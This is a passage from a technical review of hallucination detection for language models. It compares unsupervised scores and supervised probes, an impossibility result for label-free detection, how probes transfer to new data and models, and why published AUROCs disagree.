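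### Training on guessed labels

A classifier trained on guessed labels can work well even when many of the guesses are wrong. Suppose that 30% of the guesses are wrong in each of two equally large groups, and that the mistakes are unrelated to topic or style. The averages of the two guessed groups then lie 40% as far apart as the averages of the correctly labelled groups, but along the same line, so a classifier with enough data would still find the right direction. But if the guesses are wrong more often for some topics than for others, the classifier learns partly to recognise topics, and more data won't fix that.

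MIND, as first published, guesses its labels by matching entities against Wikipedia articles. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, the paper that introduces IRIS, gives an example of a wrong label. The continuation "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal" is true, but the article continued with a different entity, so MIND labels it a hallucination. The classifier may then learn to predict agreement with Wikipedia's wording.

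The IRIS paper's test of MIND fits this explanation. MIND's classifier was right about 70% of the time on held-out examples with MIND's automatic labels, but only 51% to 54% of the time on three sets with truth labels. The test puts MIND at a disadvantage because it used hidden states from a stand-in model, Llama-3.1-8B, while MIND normally uses those of the model that wrote the text.

Semantic entropy probes learn to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, so they are likely to share its weakness. Self-consistent errors have low semantic entropy, so the probe learns to treat them as safe. It can catch them only if their hidden states resemble those of answers the model is uncertain about. Lee and colleagues think the probes can't be compared directly with their paired-example results, because training the probes requires open-ended questions with several sampled answers.

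IRIS prompts a model to check a statement step by step and then say how likely it is to be true. A small neural network learns to predict that stated probability, which serves as a pseudo-label, from the hidden state at the end of the check rather than the hidden state of the statement itself. Because some pseudo-labels are wrong, training gradually mixes them with the network's own predictions and uses a loss that is less sensitive to mislabelled examples.

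The paper measures accuracy, the share of statements a detector classifies correctly, so the results are not comparable with AUROC:

| Detector | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unsupervised baseline | 87.5% | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| IRIS | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| SAPLMA, trained on truth labels | 89.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| IRIS features, trained on truth labels | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

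True-False contains mostly the short statements used to build SAPLMA. HaluEval2 consists of ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and HELM contains Wikipedia-style text written by six older models. The paper's headline gains of 3.2%, 7.0% and 10.2% are relative. In percentage points, IRIS beat the best baseline by 2.8, 4.6 and 6.3, and trailed the version trained on truth labels by 0.9, 6.2 and 9.4.

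The size of that last gap seems to depend on how accurate the pseudo-labels are. When asked to reason and give a verdict, which is close to how IRIS gets its labels, the model was right 87.5% of the time on True-False but only about 61% on HaluEval2 and 62% on HELM. IRIS did better than these verdicts on all three, so some of the mistakes probably averaged out in training. Others presumably followed a pattern that the classifier picked up, since a model that has learned a misconception is likely to confirm it when checking a statement.

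Some of the gain may come from how the paper measured accuracy. On HaluEval2's open-domain questions, IRIS, SAPLMA and the version trained on truth labels all scored 93.22%, or 55 out of 59. They probably classified every answer the same way, which gives high accuracy when nearly all the answers belong to one class. The percentages also imply that the paper tested the simple prompting baselines on all the statements, but the trained classifiers on only a held-out fifth.

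IRIS needs little data. It reached 86.3% on True-False after training on 32 statements that the model had written itself. Unlike with CCS, it is clear which end of the scale means "true", because the labels come from asking the model whether statements are true. IRIS therefore relies on the model's opinion of what is true.

### Is detection without labelled errors impossible?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that, under a particular definition of detection, a detector shown only correct statements must fail in many settings, while one that also sees labelled errors can always succeed. They interpret this as evidence that labelled errors are essential.

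The setting has an infinite list of possible statements and a list of candidate worlds, $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, each the set of statements true in it. An adversary secretly picks one of these worlds, $K$, and a set $G$ of statements that the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. At each step the adversary reveals one statement from $K$, in any order, as long as every statement in $K$ eventually appears. The detector can check whether any statement belongs to a particular candidate world or to $G$, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some step onward, all its guesses are right.

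Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector trained only on true statements can succeed exactly when it is possible to identify the real world from a set of candidates using those statements. Learning theorists have studied that identification problem since the 1960s, and in 1980 Dana Angluin found the condition that determines when it can be solved. Every candidate world $L_i$ must have a finite set of true statements, called a tell-tale, such that no other candidate world both contains the tell-tale and lies entirely inside $L_i$. After seeing the tell-tale, a learner can guess $L_i$ without the risk that the real world is a smaller one inside it.

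The proof has two halves. First, a learner that can identify the world can check the model's statements against it one at a time, and will eventually find any false one. Second, a learner with a hallucination detector can identify the world. As the learner sees more true statements, it rules out every candidate that lacks one of them. The remaining candidates contain all of $K$, but some also contain falsehoods. The learner presents each one to the detector as if it were a language model's output. The detector will eventually report hallucinations for every candidate that contains falsehoods, so the learner can discard those.

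The paper mistakenly illustrates the impossible case with a collection in which world $i$ consists of the multiples of $i$. Any world in this collection that contains $i$ also contains every multiple of $i$, so the number $i$ alone is a tell-tale for world $i$, and a detector can succeed.

Detection fails, for example, for a collection with one world where every statement is true and, for each statement, another world where only that statement is false. Suppose the model can produce every statement. The adversary holds back one statement and reveals the others. The detector must eventually report hallucinations, because the withheld statement could be false. The adversary then reveals that statement and holds back another. By repeating this, the adversary eventually reveals every statement. The model therefore never hallucinated, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

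Labelled errors make the problem easy. The adversary must now present every possible statement, each labelled true or false. The detector raises an alarm when it finds a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce. If the model hallucinates at all, such a statement appears after finitely many steps. If it doesn't, the detector never raises an alarm. This works for every collection of worlds.

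None of this determines how well detectors work on real data, because the theorem is about whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas the detectors in this field rank individual answers. A detector that always outputs "yes" would be correct for any chatbot that has ever made a mistake, but its AUROC for ranking answers would be 0.5. An AUROC of 0.7 is useful even though it falls far short of the theorem's standard.

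The detector in the theorem also has different information from HaloScope. It is given true statements and can check what the model is able to produce, but it has no access to token probabilities or hidden states. HaloScope learns from an unlabeled mixture of true and false answers, and its success depends on how the model represents them. Karbasi and colleagues say their results carry over to randomly drawn data, but this still leaves out the model's internal signals.

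The positive result is equally far from practice. Its detector works only after someone labels one of the model's own false statements, whereas SAPLMA generalises from labelled examples to new answers. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether 100 or 10,000 labels would be enough for a good probe.

The negative result also depends on having infinitely many possible statements. If there are only finitely many, such as all texts of up to 1,000 words, detection from true statements alone is always possible in the limit, because each world is finite and can serve as its own tell-tale. But the detector might have to see every true text first, which is impractical.

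## Does the advantage of supervised probes hold on new data?

The test in *OpenHalDet* favoured supervised probes because Li and colleagues trained and tested each probe on parts of the same dataset. A deployed detector will have to handle questions unlike those in the labelled data. When researchers leave the test dataset out of training, probes lose much of their accuracy, and on short answers the probability the model assigns to its answer usually works better. On long answers, neither method worked well outside the training data in the broadest test so far.

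### What a probe can learn besides truth

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, and a model gets 20% of the history questions and 80% of the chemistry questions wrong. A probe that detects only the subject, and gives every chemistry answer the higher score, correctly ranks 64% of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer and ties on another 32%. Its AUROC is 0.80, although it can't distinguish right from wrong answers within either subject. On a new dataset with only one subject, its AUROC would be 0.5. On a new dataset with both subjects where the model did better at chemistry than at history, its AUROC would be below 0.5.

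An unsupervised score has no weights to fit, so it can't learn which subjects the model often gets wrong in a particular dataset. Semantic entropy may be higher for chemistry, but only if the model's answers to chemistry questions vary more.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) lists several such shortcuts in existing datasets. Besides the question's subject, they include questions with only two possible answers, for which a predictor can learn to always give the same verdict, and incomplete reference answers. If the reference lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as hallucinations, and a predictor can learn that answers to this kind of question are often labeled that way.

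In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier that read only the question predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical questions. A probe that scored 0.74 on BBH might therefore have learned only which questions are hard, while the same score on MedQA would need another explanation.

Probes can also pick up visible features of an answer, such as its length and format. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) had models write conclusions from sets of premises and compared probes with a classifier that used ten such features. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 under transfer, and the probe reached 0.82. The model mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader could see without access to its internal states. In tests run before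 the model answered, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe under transfer.

Hidden states may still contain other information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which have the same subject and difficulty. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a measure of difficulty when answers to all questions were ranked together, but they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. Semantic entropy could not do this, because it gives every answer to a question the same score.

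Unsupervised scores can also rely on shortcuts, even though they don't learn them from labels. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, studied seven untrained detectors that flag objects in an image caption that aren't in the image. Models tend to invent objects late in a caption, so a rule that used only a word's position had an average AUROC of 0.80 over six models, compared with 0.81 for the best detector. Two detectors based on attention behaved almost exactly like the position rule, and detectors that depended on position fell close to chance when a prompt led the models to invent objects earlier. People had designed these detectors and tested them on captions where the shortcut worked.

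### The same probe with five kinds of training data

The most thorough test of transfer is *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), by Stacey, Orgad and colleagues. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mainly on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Answers average two words in three of their test sets, SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA. Answers are about 20 to 55 words long in the other three, which are PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, and the news summary sets XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

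In the main experiments, every probe had 1,800 training examples, and only the source of those examples varied. They came from the test dataset's own training data, from nine other datasets with 200 examples each, from a single other dataset for the same task, or from one or several datasets for a different task. A probe tested on TriviaQA might train only on summaries.

Stacey and colleagues graded answers on a continuous scale with AlignScore, a model that checks whether an answer agrees with the reference. AUROC needs a plain verdict of right or wrong, so they used the prediction-rejection ratio instead. Like the measure that Goloburda and colleagues used, it rests on discarding the most suspicious answers first, and it is 0 for a random order and 1 for the best possible one. With $A$ as the area under the curve of average quality among the remaining answers,

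$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{detector}} - A_{\mathrm{random}}}{A_{\mathrm{ideal}} - A_{\mathrm{random}}}.$$

If discarding at random gave an area of 0.70 and the ideal order gave 0.90, a detector with an area of 0.80 would have a PRR of 0.5.

These results are for a SAPLMA-style probe on the middle layer, except the last row, which is for maximum sequence probability (MSP). MSP needs no training. It is the model's probability for its whole answer, without the division by length that perplexity uses.

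| Training data | Llama, short answers | Gemma, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
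| None (MSP) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers from Llama, the probe led MSP by 0.06 when it had trained on the test dataset. When it trained on nine other datasets instead, it trailed MSP by 0.11, even though several of those were also question-answering sets. On Gemma, MSP beat the probe even when the probe had trained on the test dataset. Ten other supervised or partly supervised detectors did no better overall. Only one of them beat MSP on short answers in any transfer setting. It reached 0.59 on Llama after training on nine other datasets, and its score includes MSP.

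The labels in the first column make it hard to tell how much the training and test data differ. For all the question-answering tests, the "one other dataset, same task" was MedQUAD, a set of medical questions. Averaged over the three short-answer sets, probes trained on MedQUAD did worse than probes trained on a mixture of news and dialogue summaries. On TriviaQA alone, however, the Llama probe did better after training on MedQUAD (0.46) than on the summaries (0.36).

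With four times as many training examples, the Llama probe's average score on left-out datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA) rose from 0.36 to 0.40, still below MSP's average of 0.42 on the same three. Each number in the table comes from a single training run. Over five runs, the average for left-out datasets was 0.31 instead of 0.36, so the table may slightly overstate how well the probes transfer.

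The choice of unsupervised baseline matters almost as much as the choice of training data. Stacey and colleagues compared nine label-free scores, and MSP did best on short answers when averaged over both models, though a variant of SAR beat it by 0.01 on Llama. Perplexity scored 0.45 on Llama and 0.48 on Gemma. Nearly all of its gap to MSP comes from SciQ, where perplexity scored about 0.2 and MSP about 0.6. If perplexity had been the only baseline, the transferred Llama probe would have come out narrowly ahead, at 0.46 against 0.45.

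On long answers, no unsupervised score averaged more than 0.10 on either model. Transferred probes and unsupervised scores are both close to useless here, so there is no point at which one overtakes the other.

Some of this failure may come from AlignScore. When Stacey and colleagues used an LLM judge for both training and testing on PubMedQA, the Llama probe scored 0.69 after training on that dataset and 0.31 after training on nine others. On short answers, MSP still scored well above the transferred probe when they graded by exact match or word overlap instead of AlignScore.

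### Choices that look harmless on familiar data

Linear probes still did well when Stacey and colleagues trained a new one for each dataset, so the hidden states still contain information about correctness, but their relationship to correctness changes between datasets. A direction that separates right from wrong trivia answers may barely separate correct summaries from incorrect ones.

How well a probe transfers to a new task depends partly on which layer and which tokens it reads. Across six models and three test sets, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.59 when tested on the dataset it was trained on and 0.20 when trained on a different task. A probe on the last layer scored 0.55 and 0.05. Qwen2.5-3B was an exception and did better with later layers. Averaging the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, instead of reading only the last one, changed the score by 0.02 on the training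 dataset and by 0.12 after training on a different task.

Someone who uses validation data from the training dataset to pick a layer would see almost no reason to prefer the middle one. More complex classifiers, by contrast, helped little on new data.

Stacey and colleagues also tested the probe that Obeso and colleagues had released for long answers. It had far more training examples, but scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones with Llama. The test is harsh because it treats each answer as if it were a single name or date, while Obeso and colleagues built the probe to find errors inside a text.

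Earlier papers disagree about how well supervised probes transfer to new data, partly because they ran different tests. Stacey and colleagues surveyed the field and found no two papers that used the same combination of new datasets. Six of the 13 papers that tested transfer left out a strong unsupervised baseline, so readers couldn't tell whether the transferred probes still outperformed the best unsupervised methods.

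### A few labels on top of unsupervised scores

Labels can also be used to combine unsupervised scores. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* trains a small classifier to weight up to 17 uncertainty scores for a short answer, including semantic entropy, token probabilities and stated confidence. The paper tests this method on two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with nine datasets of mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long answers.

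The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 model-dataset pairs. On the five short-answer datasets, the gain averaged about 3 AUROC points. The researchers used the test set to pick the best single score, which a user couldn't do, so the practical gain might be larger. But they also reported the best of four ways to combine the scores, which favours the combination.

Gains of a point or less mean little here, because the reported scores are inconsistent by about that much. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the best score among all methods is 0.818, but the best score among text-only methods is 0.828. The overall best should be at least as high as the text-only best, so the two figures probably come from somewhat different runs.

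Some gains appeared with only 100 labelled answers. The performance of a weighted average or logistic regression often levelled off at 100 to 200 labels, while decision-tree methods needed 300 to 500. In the small runs of *OpenHalDet*, SAPLMA trained on about 60 labels performed much worse than perplexity.

So few labels are enough partly because logistic regression on 17 scores has only 18 weights to learn, compared with about 1.1 million in SAPLMA's classifier. The scores also mean roughly the same thing across subjects. High semantic entropy indicates disagreement between samples in both chemistry and history, so the regression only has to learn how much weight to give it. A probe trained on hidden states has to learn to separate any sign of truth from the answer's subject, style and format. Picking the best single score for a dataset requires labels anyway, and the same labels can be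 used to train a combination.

The combination also helps on new data. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on a related one, it beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Moving to the new dataset lowered its performance by at most 0.03. The datasets in each pair were similar, such as two sets of mathematics problems, or questions about rivers and questions about mushrooms. The researchers didn't test a move from mathematics to factual questions, or from one language model to another.

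Combining scores won't reveal an error that none of the scores detect, such as a mistake the model repeats in every sample and gives a high probability. Combining also works better when the scores are varied. A combination of scores that need only the text of several samples beat the best of those scores in 19 of 20 cases, but a combination of scores that need only the token probabilities of a single answer beat the best of them in 11 of 20. Most of the benefit therefore requires ten extra answers per question, whereas a probe needs only the hidden states the model has already computed.

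Stacey and colleagues tried a compromise that needs fewer resources. It combines a probe with MSP and gives MSP more weight when an answer's hidden state is further from the centre of the training data. Let $R$ be the share of training examples that are closer to the centre than the new answer is. The weight on MSP is $R + 0.5$, up to a maximum of 1, and the probe gets the rest. The two therefore have about equal weight for an answer near the centre, and MSP has all the weight once at least half of the training examples are closer to the centre than the answer.

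On Llama's short answers, this combination scored 0.66 when tested on the dataset it was trained on and 0.61 when trained on nine others, better than either of its components alone. Under larger shifts it matched MSP, at 0.57. On Gemma, it scored slightly below MSP on left-out datasets, and on long answers it did worse than the probe alone because the baseline it added was useless there. The researchers used SciQ, one of the three short-answer test sets, to choose between two versions of the method, but the result on the other two was similar.

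### Moving to another language model

One meaning of "transfer to another model" is applying a probe trained on model A's hidden states to model B's. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this with five pairs of models and got AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. This is unsurprising, since nothing makes two models store the same information in the same coordinates. Perplexity and semantic entropy, which need no transfer, scored about 0.63 and 0.75.

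Deng and colleagues did better by training on relations between hidden states, such as the distances between tokens, instead of on the states themselves. A simple version reached 0.62 to 0.67. Their full method also uses relations between layers and trains on several models at once. On models it had not seen, it outperformed the detectors they compared it with.

In the other case, the probe stays with its own model A and judges text that model B wrote. The coordinates stay the same, and transfer works much better. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on another model's answers, and that probes on larger models consistently did better. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports something similar for TriviaQA, including across model families. The size of the model that reads the answer mattered more than whether it had also written it. A developer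 could therefore use a single open model with a good probe to check many others, including closed ones, but would have to run that model on every answer.

Detectors trained on token probabilities fall between these two cases, because a probability means the same thing in every model. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, trained one that also uses the words the model considered at each step, so it can distinguish uncertainty between "big" and "huge" from uncertainty between "big" and "small". When transferred between Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same dataset, it beat the new model's plain confidence in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 7 for an older detector that used only the probabilities.

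A change of dataset was harder:

| Change from training to test | Plain confidence | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA to TriviaQA or back | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| The same, with a different model | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| With a source passage to without, or back | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a different model | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The 11-point advantage in the first row depends partly on a weak baseline. Goldshtein and colleagues made the open models generate 100 tokens, even after they had finished answering, and included the extra text in every score. This may weaken plain confidence more than it weakens a trained detector, which can learn to ignore the extra text.

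### How much of the lead survives?

The argument that the supervised probes' lead is an artefact relies mainly on results for short answers. Their lead there is small even when the test dataset is included in training, and Stacey and colleagues found that it reversed when they left that dataset out. *OpenHalDet* trains its probes on labels from every dataset, so its results can't show how much of their 4 to 6 point lead would remain on new data.

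But a test on familiar data is sometimes the right one. A bank whose customers ask similar questions every month can label some of the answers and train a probe on them. If the language model usually gets mortgage questions wrong, a probe that has learned to flag them is useful, even if it can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to those questions. The same-dataset score is then a fair forecast of the probe's performance until the questions or the language model change.

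The probe that Obeso and colleagues trained kept its lead on a dataset of medical questions it was not trained on. This doesn't necessarily contradict the near-zero results on long answers from Stacey and colleagues, because Obeso and colleagues scored individual details and used the same annotation method for training and testing.

Supervised probes keep their advantage on new data most clearly when a model repeats the same mistake. Tan and colleagues trained probes on SciQ and tested them on TriviaQA, and the reverse. The probes stayed well ahead of P(True) and semantic entropy on these self-consistent errors, but were almost level with semantic entropy on inconsistent ones. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so the change in data was small. Even so, the results suggest that the probes' advantage is most likely to last on errors that uncertainty measures can't detect.

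## Why do papers report different numbers for the same detector?

The studies in the previous sections each ran their own tests. A detector's score can change more from one study to the next than it does between an unsupervised detector and a supervised probe within one study. These are published AUROCs for three detectors, each on a single dataset:

| Detector and dataset | Study | Language model | AUROC |
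|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope, TruthfulQA | Du and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, first split | 0.786 |
| HaloScope, TruthfulQA | Du and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, second split | 0.764 |
| HaloScope, TruthfulQA | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.610 |
| HaloScope, TruthfulQA | Li and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.544 |
| HaloScope, TruthfulQA | *PARALLAX* | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.509 |
| SAPLMA, RAGTruth | Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.780 |
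| SAPLMA, RAGTruth | *PARALLAX* | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Kuhn and colleagues | OPT-30B | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Du and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.732 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Li and colleagues | Five models | 0.70 to 0.79 |

Only the first two rows differ in a single respect, the random split of the questions. Li and colleagues used a different language model, prompt, rule for labelling answers, layer and classifier from Du and colleagues, so we can't tell from their rows how much each change contributed. The two Llama-3.3-70B rows for HaloScope share a model and a dataset, but Li and colleagues had the model answer the questions itself, while *PARALLAX* gave it ready-made answers to read. The SAPLMA rows differ in both the source of the answers and the language model.

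Semantic entropy's scores look fairly stable across papers on TriviaQA, but not on CoQA. On CoQA, Kuhn and colleagues reported 0.77, Du and colleagues reported 0.63 with Llama 2 7B, and Li and colleagues reported 0.55 to 0.62 in their main experiments.

### Changing one thing at a time

Some researchers changed one setting and kept the rest fixed. The first three rows below come from *PARALLAX*. The others come from Du and colleagues, who used Llama 2 7B. DRIFT is a supervised probe that *PARALLAX* introduces. It normally reads four layers, but this test used one at a time.

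| What changed | Detector and dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (12 models) | SAPLMA, TruthfulQA | 0.634 to 0.874 |
| Layer (20% to 85% of the way up) | DRIFT, TruthfulQA | 0.611 to 0.718 |
| Layer (20% to 85% of the way up) | DRIFT, HaluBench | 0.741 to 0.898 |
| Part of the layer | HaloScope, TruthfulQA | 0.756 to 0.786 |
| How the model wrote the unlabelled answers | HaloScope, TruthfulQA | 0.766 or 0.786 |
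| Random split | HaloScope, TruthfulQA | 0.764 or 0.786 |
| Random split | Semantic entropy, TruthfulQA | 0.566 or 0.622 |

Changing the language model had the largest effect on the detector's score, which varied by 24 points across 12 models. All 12 read the same 1,634 answers, so the variation comes from differences in their hidden states. When a detector is tested on a model's own answers, changing the model also changes which questions are answered incorrectly, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

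The best layer to read depends on the detector and the model. HaloScope worked best on layers roughly 25% to 44% of the way up Llama 2 7B, while DRIFT worked best on layers 80% to 85% of the way up Llama-3.3-70B. A benchmark that reads every detector from the same depth will favor some detectors. The choice of tokens a probe reads also matters, though Stacey and colleagues found that it had little effect until they tested their probes on new data.

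Score differences between random splits seem to be due to chance. Du and colleagues retested 11 detectors on a second split, and the scores changed by an average of 2.8 points on TruthfulQA and 1.2 points on TyDiQA-GP, a reading-comprehension set with about 4.5 times as many test examples. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so chance alone would make the changes about 2.1 times smaller on TyDiQA-GP, close to the observed 2.3 times.

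Two studies that use separate test sets could differ by more. When Li and colleagues scored perplexity on 154 TruthfulQA answers, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.64. A second test set of that size could easily give a result 10 points away, even with identical code and settings. These intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which noticeably affected the probes that Stacey and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues used a single random seed, so they couldn't measure that variation.

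### Prompts and samples

Du and colleagues told their models to answer concisely. In their general prompt, Li and colleagues asked for helpful, accurate and honest answers, but not for short ones. Longer answers can vary more in wording, which affects perplexity and word overlap more than semantic entropy. Neither study measured the effect of the prompt on its own.

Sampling settings affect how much disagreement a detector can measure. Suppose a model answers a question with one token, giving one option a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1, and ten such samples would all agree 11% of the time. Li and colleagues drew five at the same temperature, which would all agree 33% of the time. Du and colleagues drew ten at temperature 0.5, which squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The first option's probability rises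 to 0.94, and all ten samples would agree 55% of the time. When all the samples agree, semantic entropy is zero, so the model appears certain.

Li and colleagues also limited sampling to the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reached 0.9. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.92, the model would never choose any other, however many samples they drew. Neither they nor Du and colleagues report how their sampling-based scores change with these settings.

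### Scores that rest on five wrong answers

In *OpenHalDet*, lexical similarity scored 0.68 with Qwen3-8B and 0.98 with Qwen3-14B on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. This 30-point gap is based on very few wrong answers, so it is weak evidence that the detector works better with the larger model.

AUROC is a count of correctly ordered pairs, so the scores make it possible to work out how many pairs there were. All 17 SVAMP scores for Qwen3-8B are multiples of 1/804 to within rounding, and 16 of the 17 for Qwen3-14B are multiples of 1/675. The SVAMP test had 140 answers with Llama-3.2-3B. If the Qwen tests were the same size, the only way to get 804 pairs is to have groups of 6 and 134, and the only way to get 675 is to have groups of 5 and 135. The small groups are almost certainly the wrong answers, because the questions are easy for these models. (The method also works where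 the answer is known. The HumanEval scores for Llama-3.2-3B fit 230 pairs, or 10 times 23, and that test had 33 answers.)

With only five wrong answers, each determines a fifth of the AUROC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by 20 points. SVAMP also counts as much as any other dataset in the overall average, and it accounts for nearly all of the 1.8 points that lexical similarity gained in that average between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

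The HotpotQA scores for Qwen3-8B have a similar problem, since they are based on at most 129 answers, compared with 996 for Llama-3.2-3B on the same test. Li and colleagues exclude abstentions and answers that the judge failed to label, but they don't report how many they excluded here. Self-evaluation scored 0.97 on these answers and 0.72 on HotpotQA with Qwen3-14B.

### One name, several programs

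To run 16 detectors in one pipeline, Li and colleagues had to adapt many of them. They describe their versions in detail, so it is possible to compare them with the originals:

| Detector | As published | In *OpenHalDet* |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | DeBERTa or GPT-3.5 judges entailment | RoBERTa judges entailment |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | Ignores the "neutral" verdict; scores each sentence | Counts "neutral"; uses the worst sentence |
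| EigenScore | Last token, middle layer | Average over tokens, last available layer |
| Length-normalised entropy | Divides by answer length | Formula has no division by length |
| HaloScope | Last token; layer chosen on validation data; more weight on the strongest directions | Average over tokens; last available layer; equal weights |
| SAPLMA | Best of five layers | Last available layer |

The "last available" layer may be the last one in a window around the middle of the model rather than the model's final layer, because the pipeline can save either every layer or only that window. In the timing tests it saved only the window. To reproduce the EigenScore results, someone would need to know which layers Li and colleagues saved for the main experiments.

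They replaced DeBERTa with RoBERTa, a similar language model, because DeBERTa would not run on their system. They didn't test how often the two models disagree. With five samples, one missed match among equivalent answers raises the entropy from 0 to 0.50, compared with 0.33 for ten samples, so the entailment model's mistakes matter more here than in the original method.

The missing division by length could matter a great deal. If every token has the same probability, length-normalised entropy should be the same for a 20-token answer as for a 5-token one. The formula in *OpenHalDet* gives the longer answer an uncertainty score four times as high, unless the stored log-probabilities are already averages per token, which is unclear from the description.

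The stored log-probabilities also set the weights in semantic entropy. Suppose two long answers have log-probabilities of −40 and −45. Their weights are 0.993 and 0.007. If the answers reach different conclusions, the entropy is only 0.04, whereas equal weights would give 0.69. This may be why semantic entropy scored 0.50 to 0.53 on the two sets of arithmetic problems with the smaller Llama models, while lexical similarity scored 0.66 to 0.77 on the same samples. Another possible reason is that two worked solutions rarely entail each other, even when they reach the same result.

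Length-normalised entropy has an overall AUROC of 0.648 with Qwen3-8B and 0.647 with Qwen3-14B. This makes it look more consistent than it is, because the code apparently fell back on perplexity for most datasets with Qwen3-8B but not with Qwen3-14B.

Small changes to a prompt can also create an almost new detector. Du and colleagues asked the model to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False" and measured the probability of "A". This scored 0.56 on TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues asked the model to end its reply with "Correct" or "Incorrect", and this version of self-evaluation scored 0.76 to 0.88 on five newer models. The replies in their timing tests averaged 68 tokens, so the model apparently explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. Newer models may also be better judges of their own answers. The studies differ in both model and prompt, so we can't tell which explains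 the higher scores.

### Two tests of the same model

Li and colleagues and *PARALLAX* both tested Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA:

| Detector | Li and colleagues | *PARALLAX* | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.834 | 0.526 | 31 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.776 | 0.520 | 26 |
| PRISM | 0.711 | 0.628 | 8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.628 | 0.558 | 7 |
| SAPLMA | 0.811 | 0.751 | 6 |
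| HaloScope | 0.544 | 0.509 | 3 |
| EigenScore | 0.590 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Self-evaluation or P(True) | 0.646 | 0.679 | −3 |

The scores for MIND and the semantic entropy probe differ most between the two studies, and these are also the two detectors whose training labels differed. Li and colleagues trained both on truth labels. *PARALLAX* trained MIND on labels guessed from entropy and trained the probe to predict semantic entropy. Neither study used the Wikipedia procedure that Su and colleagues designed for MIND, so three different detectors now have that name. The scores for the other six detectors differ by at most 8 points, even though one study used the model's own answers and the other used ready-made ones. Some of that agreement could be a coincidence, especially for detectors that scored close to 0.5 in both studies.

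Published numbers can also conflict within a single paper. For DRIFT with Llama-3.3-70B on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, *PARALLAX* gives an AUROC of 0.55 in its main results, 0.40 in its transfer results and 0.89 in a table meant to verify the high scores. On HaluBench, it gives both 0.915 and 0.804. The tables probably come from different versions of the experiments. A later paper that copied one of these figures as a baseline could make its own method look much better or worse.

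### What happened to HaloScope and SAPLMA?

The choice of language model alone is unlikely to explain HaloScope's drop on TruthfulQA. Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four models and got scores of 0.73 to 0.82, while Li and colleagues tested it on five and got 0.54 to 0.61. Even the closest scores from the two studies differ by 0.12.

The models in the second study are newer, and their errors might be harder to detect. Perplexity provides a rough check because its formula leaves little room for implementations to differ. It scored 0.57 and 0.59 in the first study and 0.56 to 0.69 in the second, so detection on TruthfulQA did not become harder in general. This suggests that HaloScope scored lower because of how Li and colleagues rebuilt it, although a change in how newer models represent truth could also hurt HaloScope without affecting perplexity.

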